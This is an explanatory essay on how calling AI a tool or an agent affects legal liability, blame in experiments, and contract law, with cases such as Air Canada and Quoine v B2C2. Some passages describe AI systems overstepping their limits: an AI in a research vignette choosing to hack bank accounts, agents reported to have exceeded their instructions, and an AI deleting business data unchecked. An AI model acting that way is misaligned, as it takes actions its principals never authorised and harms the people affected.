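# Tool or Agent: How the Description of AI Shapes Liability and Oversight

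## Tools, agents and the ways responsibility is assigned

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, answer customers' questions, plan work shifts and carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. When one of these systems harms somebody, a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible. Lawyers use the term attribution for the step in which the law treats an act, statement or decision as belonging to a particular person or company. Attribution is easy when a carpenter hits somebody with a hammer. It is more disputed with AI software, because people disagree about whether the software is more like a tool, as the hammer is, or an agent, as the carpenter is.

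Tool framing describes an AI system as an instrument that people use and attributes its effects to them. Agent framing describes it as something that decides and acts itself. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, reassures anxious workers that chatbots and AI agents (software that carries out tasks of many steps) are simply instruments for getting their jobs done. Fortune (2026) reported the remark under a headline that likened AI agents to overbearing managers. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not merely a tool, since it can learn and decide independently. Neither man was making a legal argument, but lawyers and legislators use the same two descriptions, and money can depend on which one they choose.

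### Three meanings of "agent"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent" itself. The British judge Lord Herschell complained in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law review article on what agency law can teach about AI, quotes the line as a caution. Since Herschell's time, computer scientists have added their own meaning.

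In everyday English, an agent is anything that acts or has an effect, such as a cleaning agent. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. Calling software an agent in this sense is almost uninformative, since every computer program does something.

In computer science, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with limited supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists its properties as independent planning and action, operation without step-by-step human control, and goal-directed behaviour that needs little human intervention. Kolt describes how such agents are usually built. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. They connect it to other software that lets it split a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information, and call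 on outside services such as a search engine or a payment system. Given the goal of an overseas holiday, such a system would compare destinations, draw up an itinerary and book the flights. The model generates this sequence as it goes along, without a programmer writing it in advance, which is also why its behaviour is hard to predict. The technical definition does not require the software to have legal authority for what it does.

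A legal agent is a person or company authorised to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, the principal must show that it wants the legal agent to act on its behalf, and the legal agent must consent. Once both have agreed, the legal agent owes the principal loyalty and care. Contracts that the legal agent makes within its authority bind the principal, even when the principal dislikes them.

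Authority can also extend beyond the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who at 3 p.m. tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one. Nobody approved the expense, but the boss has to pay because a reasonable assistant would probably have thought the instruction covered it.

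An AI agent given the same instruction would also choose its own means, which is why people move from the technical sense of "agent" to the legal one. Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake. Software does not consent to anything, and the threat of a lawsuit or lost pay does not discipline it as it does a human assistant. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be a legal agent at common law. But a company clearly can be the legal agent of another company while its software does the work. So "the agent" in "the agent turned her down" may mean a program or the firm that sells it, and the consequences are very different.

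### Who gains from each description

It would be convenient if tool framing always favoured injured people and agent framing always favoured companies. Neither does.

A comment in the Restatement plainly frames computer programs as tools, describing them, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This framing helps anyone with a complaint against the user, who cannot shift the blame to the program. It also helps the seller, who can argue that it only supplied a tool and that the customer chose how to use it. It may be worst for the employee who operates the software, because if it was only a tool, the decision looks like the work of whoever clicked the button.

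Desai and Riedl defend tool framing for the sake of accountability. They argue that crediting software with human abilities could lead towards legal personhood for software, and so towards a liability shield for the people behind it. Air Canada tried a defence of this kind after a chatbot on its website wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. A defendant can also make a milder argument without claiming that the software is a separate entity. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes AI systems whose decisions their developers neither programmed explicitly nor could entirely foresee, and a defendant can use that description to argue that it did not expect what the system did.

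Agent framing can equally support stricter duties. A bill from the American senator Mark Warner, the *AI AGENT Act*, starts from the premise that AI agents act autonomously and make decisions with minimal human oversight. According to his office's summary, software with access to someone's email and credit cards must therefore behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a trustee or a lawyer must. The bill would create a duty of loyalty to the user and a registry at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The summary places the duty of loyalty on the AI agents themselves, although any penalty would presumably have to fall on the company that supplies them. English law offers a parallel without a statute. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a panel of legal experts there concluded that the more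 a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

Scholars who disagree about whether AI agents are tools are closer on who should be held responsible. Kolt calls AI agents actors and says they are more than "mere tools", while Desai and Riedl insist that they are tools. Yet Kolt wants the law to divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents, and Desai and Riedl worry above all about accountability shifting away from people. They disagree mostly about whether AI agents are better restrained by rules written for human representatives or by the technical controls of ordinary software. Ordinary listeners may react to the label differently, and researchers have run experiments on whether it changes whom they blame.

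### Liability after harm, duties before it

Courts decide who is liable by applying older legal concepts, none of which is defined in terms of tools or agents. The clearest recent account of how these concepts apply to AI is a legal statement on AI harms in English private law, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement does not bind any court, but leading technology barristers wrote it, and few AI cases have reached the courts.

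Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and thereby caused foreseeable harm. A typical example is a shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign. For AI, according to Whittaker's summary of the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses that it could not foresee or that others failed to test. Liability therefore depends heavily on foreseeability, so a defendant could argue that the AI's behaviour came as a surprise. Blycha and colleagues answer that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it came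 about. In their view, published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have made unpredictability itself a foreseeable risk.

Under strict liability, someone hurt by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless. This is a considerable advantage for someone injured by AI, because proving carelessness may depend on what happened inside an opaque model. English law imposes liability without fault only in limited product cases, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains. Whether legislators should impose strict liability on every organisation that deploys an AI agent is still an open question. Blycha and colleagues fear that organisations would stop using the technology without better ways to manage and insure the exposure. They may be right, though they also propose their own infrastructure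 for managing that exposure.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. According to the UK statement, it cannot apply where the only wrongdoer is a machine, because AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. In practice, this leads lawyers to look for a person who did something wrong while using the AI, however small that person's part was.

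These rules all apply after harm has happened, whereas oversight duties apply earlier. A legislator may require a company to test a system, register it, keep records or arrange human oversight, which lets a person understand, override or stop the system. A regulator can usually enforce these duties before anyone is harmed, and a company that has met all of them may still lose a lawsuit afterwards. Agent framing stresses the software's independence, and the difference in timing helps to explain why companies use it in litigation to distance themselves from harm, while legislators use it to argue for stricter control.

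Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports on three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who propose borrowing from medieval English animal law. They would sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held responsible for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because it is low risk and has a clear owner who must correct its mistakes. An AI system that ranks patients in an emergency room is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Open-source models that thousands of developers copy and modify are foxes, and dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are wolves. The scheme usefully links liability to advance control, but it assumes that the owner can be identified, and several companies may share control of commercial AI software.

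### The chain of actors

A typical chain starts with a model developer, the company that trains a general-purpose model. An application vendor builds a product on that model for a particular job. The deploying organisation buys the product and uses it on its own customers, patients or applicants. A human reviewer there may check its output. The last party is the affected person, who often has no contract with anyone else in the chain and may not know the others exist.

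Each party shapes the result differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) lists responsibilities that run from defining the problem, through collecting and labelling data, to training, testing and deployment. Control is even more complicated with AI agents. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how one party trains the model, another may host it and write its standing instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and the user types a request, all of which affect a single output. A scholar featured in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls the developers "shadow principals" because their influence over an AI agent persists after the sale, but agency law has no category for it.

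The companies in the chain can settle some of this by contract, agreeing among themselves who bears which risk, and the UK statement treats contract as the main way of dividing liability between them. Someone must still establish which company controlled or influenced a given output, and Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that this may be considerably harder than in conventional technology deals. A contract between a vendor and its customer also generally does not take away a third party's right to sue either of them.

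### A rejection at 2 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it buys screening software from a vendor. The vendor built the software on another company's general-purpose language model and added its own instructions and scoring scale. The retailer enters the requirements for a shop manager's job and sets the minimum score an application needs to proceed.

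At 2 a.m., when nobody at the retailer is at work, the software scores a 52-year-old woman's job application below the cutoff and marks it as rejected. The next morning a recruiter opens a list of the night's rejections, selects them all and clicks "approve". The applicant receives an email saying that the retailer has rejected her application.

The parties can disagree about who rejected the applicant. The model's developer did not know about the retailer's vacancy. The vendor wrote the scoring instructions but can point out that the retailer chose the cut-off. The retailer can reply that it bought the software because the vendor knew how to assess applicants, and that a recruiter approved the result. The recruiter can say that the applications were already marked as rejected when he arrived, and that nobody expected him to open each one. Agent framing treats the software as having rejected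 her overnight, while tool framing treats the retailer as having rejected her in the morning with the software's help.

The retailer's computer records would show the score, the time and the recruiter's click, and that the software had permission to change the status of an application. Blycha and colleagues stress that this technical permission does not establish who is legally responsible for the act. The applicant wants to know whether her age had anything to do with it, and she has to work out whom to ask.

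## How calling AI a tool or an agent changes whom people blame

Before anyone tested the idea on AI, psychologists found that wording could shift blame. In one experiment, some participants read that a woman reaching for a napkin "toppled the candle" and set a tablecloth on fire, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, took this result as a reason to ask what happens to blame when software is the subject of the sentence.

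In most experiments on blame and AI, researchers write two or more versions of a short fictional story, called a vignette. They assign each participant a version at random and ask who was responsible for the harm. With enough participants, a clear difference between the groups' answers should come from whatever differs between the versions. Some researchers changed only the words used to describe the AI. Others changed what the AI did in the story, and this had a much larger effect than changing the words.

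### The same harm in different words

Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of a text about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that gave dangerous advice for treating a cold. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, then "made an error". In the instrument version, a company created Dr. A.I., which "was designed to provide" advice from the company's data, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Both versions ended with several people in hospital, one person dead and the families preparing to sue the company. The final sample of 122 students at the University of South Carolina rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100.

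The average responsibility ratings hardly differed between the two wordings. The company scored 72 under agent wording and 69 under instrument wording, the AI 50 and 49, and the patients 43 and 42. Petersen and Almor considered the averages a poor guide because many students had answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used regression models suited to such clustered answers, which also accounted for each student's reported experience with AI. In these models, agent wording lowered the responsibility students assigned to the company, a result just within the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It raised the responsibility assigned to the AI only among students with little AI experience. Petersen and Almor concluded that agent wording is dangerous because it can lead even people experienced with AI to excuse AI companies.

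The finding about the company is fragile. The raw averages point slightly the other way. The published coefficients for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which would normally mean the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, yet Petersen and Almor describe it as growing stronger. The two versions also differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version mentions an "error" and only the instrument version mentions the company's data. As Petersen and Almor acknowledge, most of the participants were first- and second-year students who rated their own AI experience very low, so the "experienced" group may not have known much about AI.

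An earlier experiment found that describing AI as an agent led people to assign more responsibility to those who build it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist. Those who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They divided a hypothetical $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved in much the same way.

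The two results may be compatible. In the story about Dr. A.I., one company both built the chatbot and offered it to the public. In the story about art, the builder and the user were different people, and describing the AI as an agent mainly helped the user. If that pattern holds outside art, a business that buys AI software has more to gain than the vendor does when the software is described as an agent.

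In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University study, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in human-like terms or an AI described in mechanical terms. Participants blamed the human less than the AIs and trusted the human more, but how the AI was described made no significant difference. This result does not prove that wording never matters, but together with the almost identical averages in the Dr. A.I. experiment, it suggests that any effect of wording alone is small and depends on the story.

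### Calling it a tool and blaming it anyway

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested whether seeing software as a tool is enough to leave responsibility with its user. They gave 746 people a story about a driver whose car has an AI warning assistant. Versions of the story differed in whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate, whether it was active, and whether the car crashed. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

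When the car crashed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's rating was 47 points higher. The driver was still rated 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant received about as much credit as the driver. Yet participants firmly agreed, in every version, that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a human-sounding voice does not explain the result.

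Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the same crash stories, but with the warning coming from an ordinary device instead of an AI. These participants assigned the device no significant share of the responsibility. The two groups took part in separate studies, so the comparison is weaker than a single randomised experiment. But it suggests that mentioning AI can be enough to make people assign some responsibility to a system, even when they would agree that it is a tool.

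### How much the AI decided for itself

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed what the AI did. In their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three versions:

- **Low agency:** Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
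- **Medium agency:** Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking as the means.
- **High agency:** Brown only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI sets itself the goal of getting money and influence.

Participants rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. They used a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each rating, so they could give one a higher score without giving the other a lower one.

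| AI's agency in the story | Causality: AI | Causality: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Once the AI chose the illegal means, it overtook the human on both measures. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Participants seem to have cared who decided to hack the bank, and hardly at all about how independent the AI was in general.

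These differences are far larger than any in the Dr. A.I. experiment, but they come from the wording as well as the facts. In the medium version, which is full of agent wording, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The low version calls Brown "a malicious user". The medium version therefore has different events, a more human-like AI and a more innocent Brown, and Carro and Lagnado's design cannot show how much each of these contributed.

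They next swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human hacked the bank. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose hacking, the human scored about 93 for causality and the AI about 27. When the AI explicitly ordered the hack, the human who obeyed still scored well above it. The gap in blame was widest when the hacker was following an explicit order, with a rating of 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. Even an AI that independently chose to hack the bank received less blame than a human who did the same, 74 against 94.

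Another version added the company that developed the AI. In the medium-agency story, this developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants judged the developer about as causal as the AI. Compared with the story that had no developer, ratings of the user fell significantly, even though the user had now been careless, and ratings of the AI barely changed. In the low-agency story, where the developer knew that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, ratings of the user fell less.

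Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will answer for what highly autonomous systems do. Their participants kept looking for a responsible human. But the developer's carelessness seems to have made the user look less to blame, and a business sued over its use of AI might hope for the same effect by drawing attention to the vendor's carelessness.

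A further experiment described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the medium-agency story, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28, though his actions were the same. Real AI agents have many components, and a technical witness would have good reason to describe them all. The user was a private individual, so it is unknown whether listing more components would also lower blame for a company.

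### An AI employee on the organisation chart

The participants in these experiments judged the conduct of strangers, whereas *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the label changes how managers treat work that they have to approve themselves. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 23% reported that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart.

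A week later the researchers invited the same managers to an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. Everyone in the same field received identical documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

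Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. The effects were concentrated among managers whose organisations already listed AI on their organisational charts. In that subgroup, managers who believed an AI employee had written the drafts reviewed them less accurately than those who believed they had used an AI tool. The share who asked for an additional review was also 22 percentage points higher than the tool group's 50%. When they divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave about 9 fewer points to themselves and 8 more to the AI.

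Articles about the experiment give two figures for the loss of accuracy. The paper's figure, 16%, is the drop in managers' F1 score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were justified. The score fell by 0.069 from 0.44. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, the consulting firm's summary of an article in Harvard Business Review, says that managers identified 18% fewer errors. The closest match in the paper is the share of errors caught, which fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The gap may come from rounding or from a different draft, since the March paper was marked preliminary and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* mentions a later version from July.

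More importantly, BCG's summary refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning that the effects come from a subgroup. If 23% of the final sample had AI on the chart, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The difference between the two kinds of organisation was significant at conventional levels for the accuracy and extra-review effects, but only at the looser 10% level for the accountability effects.

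The researchers could randomise the label, but not which companies put AI agents on their organisation charts. Those companies are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and they may differ in other ways too. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern. The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" their software, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have relaxed because ALEX-3 seemed proven.

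The human label produced no comparable drop in accuracy, which suggests that managers don't simply check less whenever an employee, human or AI, has done the work. They seem to have treated the AI employee as responsible for the work without supervising it as they would a person. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports an interview with a manager whose organisation has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

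Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the results amount to people "passing the buck" and creating work for others. That is a fair description of the accountability scores, but less so of the extra reviews. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review when they had caught less than half of the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had caught most. In organisations with AI on their organisation chart, calling the AI an employee made managers' requests match their performance more often. These managers had checked less well, so they were right to want a second reader, although a company would presumably prefer that they had caught the errors.

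### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

When people blame an AI system in a lawsuit rather than a survey, someone else has to bear its share of the blame, because software cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who bears that share in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, using 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. After learning a simplified version of the legal tests for negligence, each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

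In Phase 1 of the experiment, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. In Phase 2, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide 100% of the fault again among the other three. In Phase 3, participants learned legal rules that convert fault into money, then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed them the financial result.

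In Phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and thought the company behind it deserved no separate blame because the company "wasn't directly involved". That juror framed the AI as an agent without being prompted to. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. Jurors who thought the AI systems in their own lives could plan and control themselves were barely more likely to assign the AI fault (correlation 0.12). Blaming the AI therefore does not seem to require much belief that it has a mind.

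Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 individual judgments. If the deploying company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the company should have taken on the AI's entire share of the blame in Phase 2. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), it did not. Nguyen and colleagues say that some of the AI's share "leaked" to others: to the user in 31 judgments, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

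That measure may be too strict. A juror who only wants to keep the other three in the same proportions has to raise all their shares, and American courts commonly do something similar when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. Measured against proportional shares, leakage remained in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actively shifted blame towards victims and users, but the higher one matters to anyone who thinks the company should carry the whole of its software's share. Nguyen and colleagues use that position as a benchmark without fully committing to it.

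Neither figure comes with a control group, because every participant was told that AI cannot bear fault and nobody repeated the task without being told. Some of the changes may therefore be ordinary second thoughts, especially since a shift of little more than one percentage point could count as leakage when the AI's original share was small.

### How small shares become large sums

In Phase 1, three jurors in the leaked manuscript case each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deploying company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's 15% differently. Suppose the victim lost $100,000, the law reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share.

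| Juror | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | Victim can recover | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror 167 gave the AI's whole share to the company, and juror 99 divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Juror 33 moved so much fault to the victim and the user that the company ended up with less than before. The victim's real loss may be larger than the table shows, because the user is usually poorer than the company and may be unable to pay.

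Many American states add a threshold, and under one common rule a victim who bears 50% or more of the fault recovers nothing. A hypothetical juror might first assign 44% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the company, 16% to the user and 20% to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the company, the victim stays at 44% and recovers $56,000 of the $100,000. If the juror instead scales up the remaining shares in proportion, the victim's share becomes 44 ÷ 80, or 55%, and the victim recovers nothing, even if the juror's opinion of the victim hasn't changed.

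If the AI's original share of fault is *a* and the victim's is *v*, both as fractions, proportional rescaling brings the victim to the 50% bar when *v* ÷ (1 − *a*) reaches one half. To reach the bar, the victim's original share must be 50% if the AI has no fault, but only 40% if the AI has 20%.

Jurors could adjust their findings to avoid such a result. In Phase 3, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they do, using four rules that contain thresholds. One bars the victim from recovering at 50% fault, as in the example, and a stricter one bars recovery for any fault by the victim. The other two concern joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the entire award from any one defendant who meets the threshold. That threshold is any fault at all under one rule and at least 51% under the other.

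Only 10 of the 258 judgments under a threshold rule crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. Three of the 131 judgments in the comparison group crossed the equivalent threshold. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the chance of a finding favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and otherwise repeated the earlier reasons. On a loss of $100,000, that one point would be worth $51,000 to the victim. The jurors who crossed a threshold and gave reasons tended to offer new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money.

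Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever careless deployers and users of generative AI cause the same harm. Under juror 33's division, the victim could collect the full $75,000 from the company even if the user could not pay. Because few jurors adjusted their findings to reach a particular result, the researchers expect little risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The proposal would not help when the victim alone bears the AI's share, which happened in 24% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. The researchers acknowledge that it would also raise costs for small companies that deploy AI.

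### From vignettes to courtrooms

The mock-juror experiment is the closest of these studies to a trial, but it differs from one in basic ways. Real American verdict forms do not list an AI system among the parties that can be at fault, so jurors would go straight to something like Phase 2, and nobody would learn how much they might have blamed the software. Real jurors also deliberate together, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' participants each answered alone.

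A vignette also states as fact things that the parties to a lawsuit would dispute. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. In court, the company might make that claim, and the victim's lawyer might use the system's instructions and permissions to show that someone had made the choice likely. The jury would hear one side call the software a tool and the other call it an autonomous agent. None of these experiments tested what happens when people hear both descriptions, and competing descriptions could cancel out much of a small wording effect.

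Many decisions about AI never reach a jury. A tribunal decided the Air Canada case, and judges and regulators apply most of the employment and data protection rules for automated decisions. They have to give legal reasons, which probably limits how much a choice of verb influences them, although no judges took part in these experiments. Carro and Lagnado argue that legal findings about causation often rest on common sense, so ordinary intuitions may still have some influence. Those intuitions may also matter before a trial, because lawyers decide whether to settle partly by guessing how a jury would react.

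## Can software be a legal agent or a legal person?

In common-law systems such as those of the United States and England, software cannot be a legal agent, however capable it is, because only a legal person can act as one. Legal persons include human beings, companies, associations and governments, all of which can hold rights and owe obligations. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a computer program can do neither. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, puts a program that enters into transactions by itself in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The company that supplies the program can be a legal agent, which matters when employers buy hiring software.

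An employer normally escapes vicarious liability when an employee goes on a "frolic", pursuing some purpose of their own outside the job. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not like that employee. Its user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the fault. A company that persuaded a court to treat its AI agent as an employee might therefore gain a defence that it does not have with a tool.

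American statutes call some software an "agent", but the word has had no effect on who is responsible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual reviewing it. But the Act's definition of a person excludes electronic agents, and its official commentary describes them as machines and as their users' tools. A federal statute of 2000, known as E-SIGN, similarly upholds contracts made through electronic agents as long as the law can attribute the program's actions to the person to be bound. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

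### How a contract forms while everyone is asleep

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and terms on which both sides appear to agree. Suppose a café owner sets up an AI agent to keep the café stocked. At 3 a.m. it orders 20,000 paper cups from a wholesaler, whose sales software accepts the order and charges the owner's card. Neither the owner nor anyone at the wholesaler knows about the order until the morning.

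Courts dealt with contracts made through machines long before AI. In a 1971 English case about an automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the car park's owner made an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the motorist accepted by putting the money in. In 2007 the English High Court took a similar view of software that sold insurance policies. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, so each policy bound them even when they did not know the software had issued it. On this reasoning, the wholesaler agreed to be bound when it put its sales software online, and the café owner did so when giving the AI agent a card and a task.

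Statutes remove the remaining objection, that no human looked at the terms. Under the uniform act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The AI agent's order therefore counts as the owner's, and the acceptance sent by the wholesaler's software counts as the wholesaler's.

The owner, who had wanted 2,000 cups, now needs an ordinary contract defence, and the obvious one is unilateral mistake. A party that knows the other side is mistaken about a term generally cannot enforce the contract against them. A human sales clerk who had dealt with the café for years might have suspected a slip, but nobody at the wholesaler was awake to notice.

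### Whose knowledge counts

The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed the same difficulty, with far more money at stake, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software that needed almost no human intervention. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. The program lost its connection to outside market prices, and orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy the cryptocurrency ether at the best price available.

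B2C2's software set a price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine discovered and cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The price came from a fallback of 10 bitcoin that Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written nearly all of its trading software, had deliberately included. It let the software keep running if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. It asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where, it said, nobody would have agreed to such a price.

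The majority refused to imagine any such meeting, because the parties had chosen a way of trading in which neither would review the terms before a contract formed. It looked instead at the programmer, because both sides' software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and so could do only what somebody had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They counted anything he learned up to the moment the contract formed, so that a programmer who discovers an error and leaves the software running cannot profit from it.

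The trial judge had found that Boonen wanted mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the majority let that finding stand. It also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. Boonen had answered that question himself the morning after the trades, in an email to Quoine headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Since nobody outside the dispute had relied on the trades, Lord Mance thought the court could safely undo them. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that traders should not have to accept the results when a computer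 has plainly gone wrong.

The majority's approach gives traders certainty. Lord Mance's approach would let a losing trader argue in hindsight that the price was absurd, though he would have confined relief to errors that anyone could recognise at once. But the majority's test fits AI agents badly. Nobody writes a line of code telling a language model to order 20,000 cups, so a court looking for the programmer's state of mind would have to choose among the model's developer, the vendor that wrote the standing instructions and the owner who typed the request. It would probably find that none of them had thought about the order. If a business's ignorance of a mistake always saves the contract, the business could keep the benefit of other people's obvious errors by leaving its sales to software. The trial judge in Quoine recognised the limit of his reasoning and expected the law to develop further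 for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### A model law that avoids the word "decision"

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to settle some of these points in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The text, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so its scope includes AI agents built on language models.

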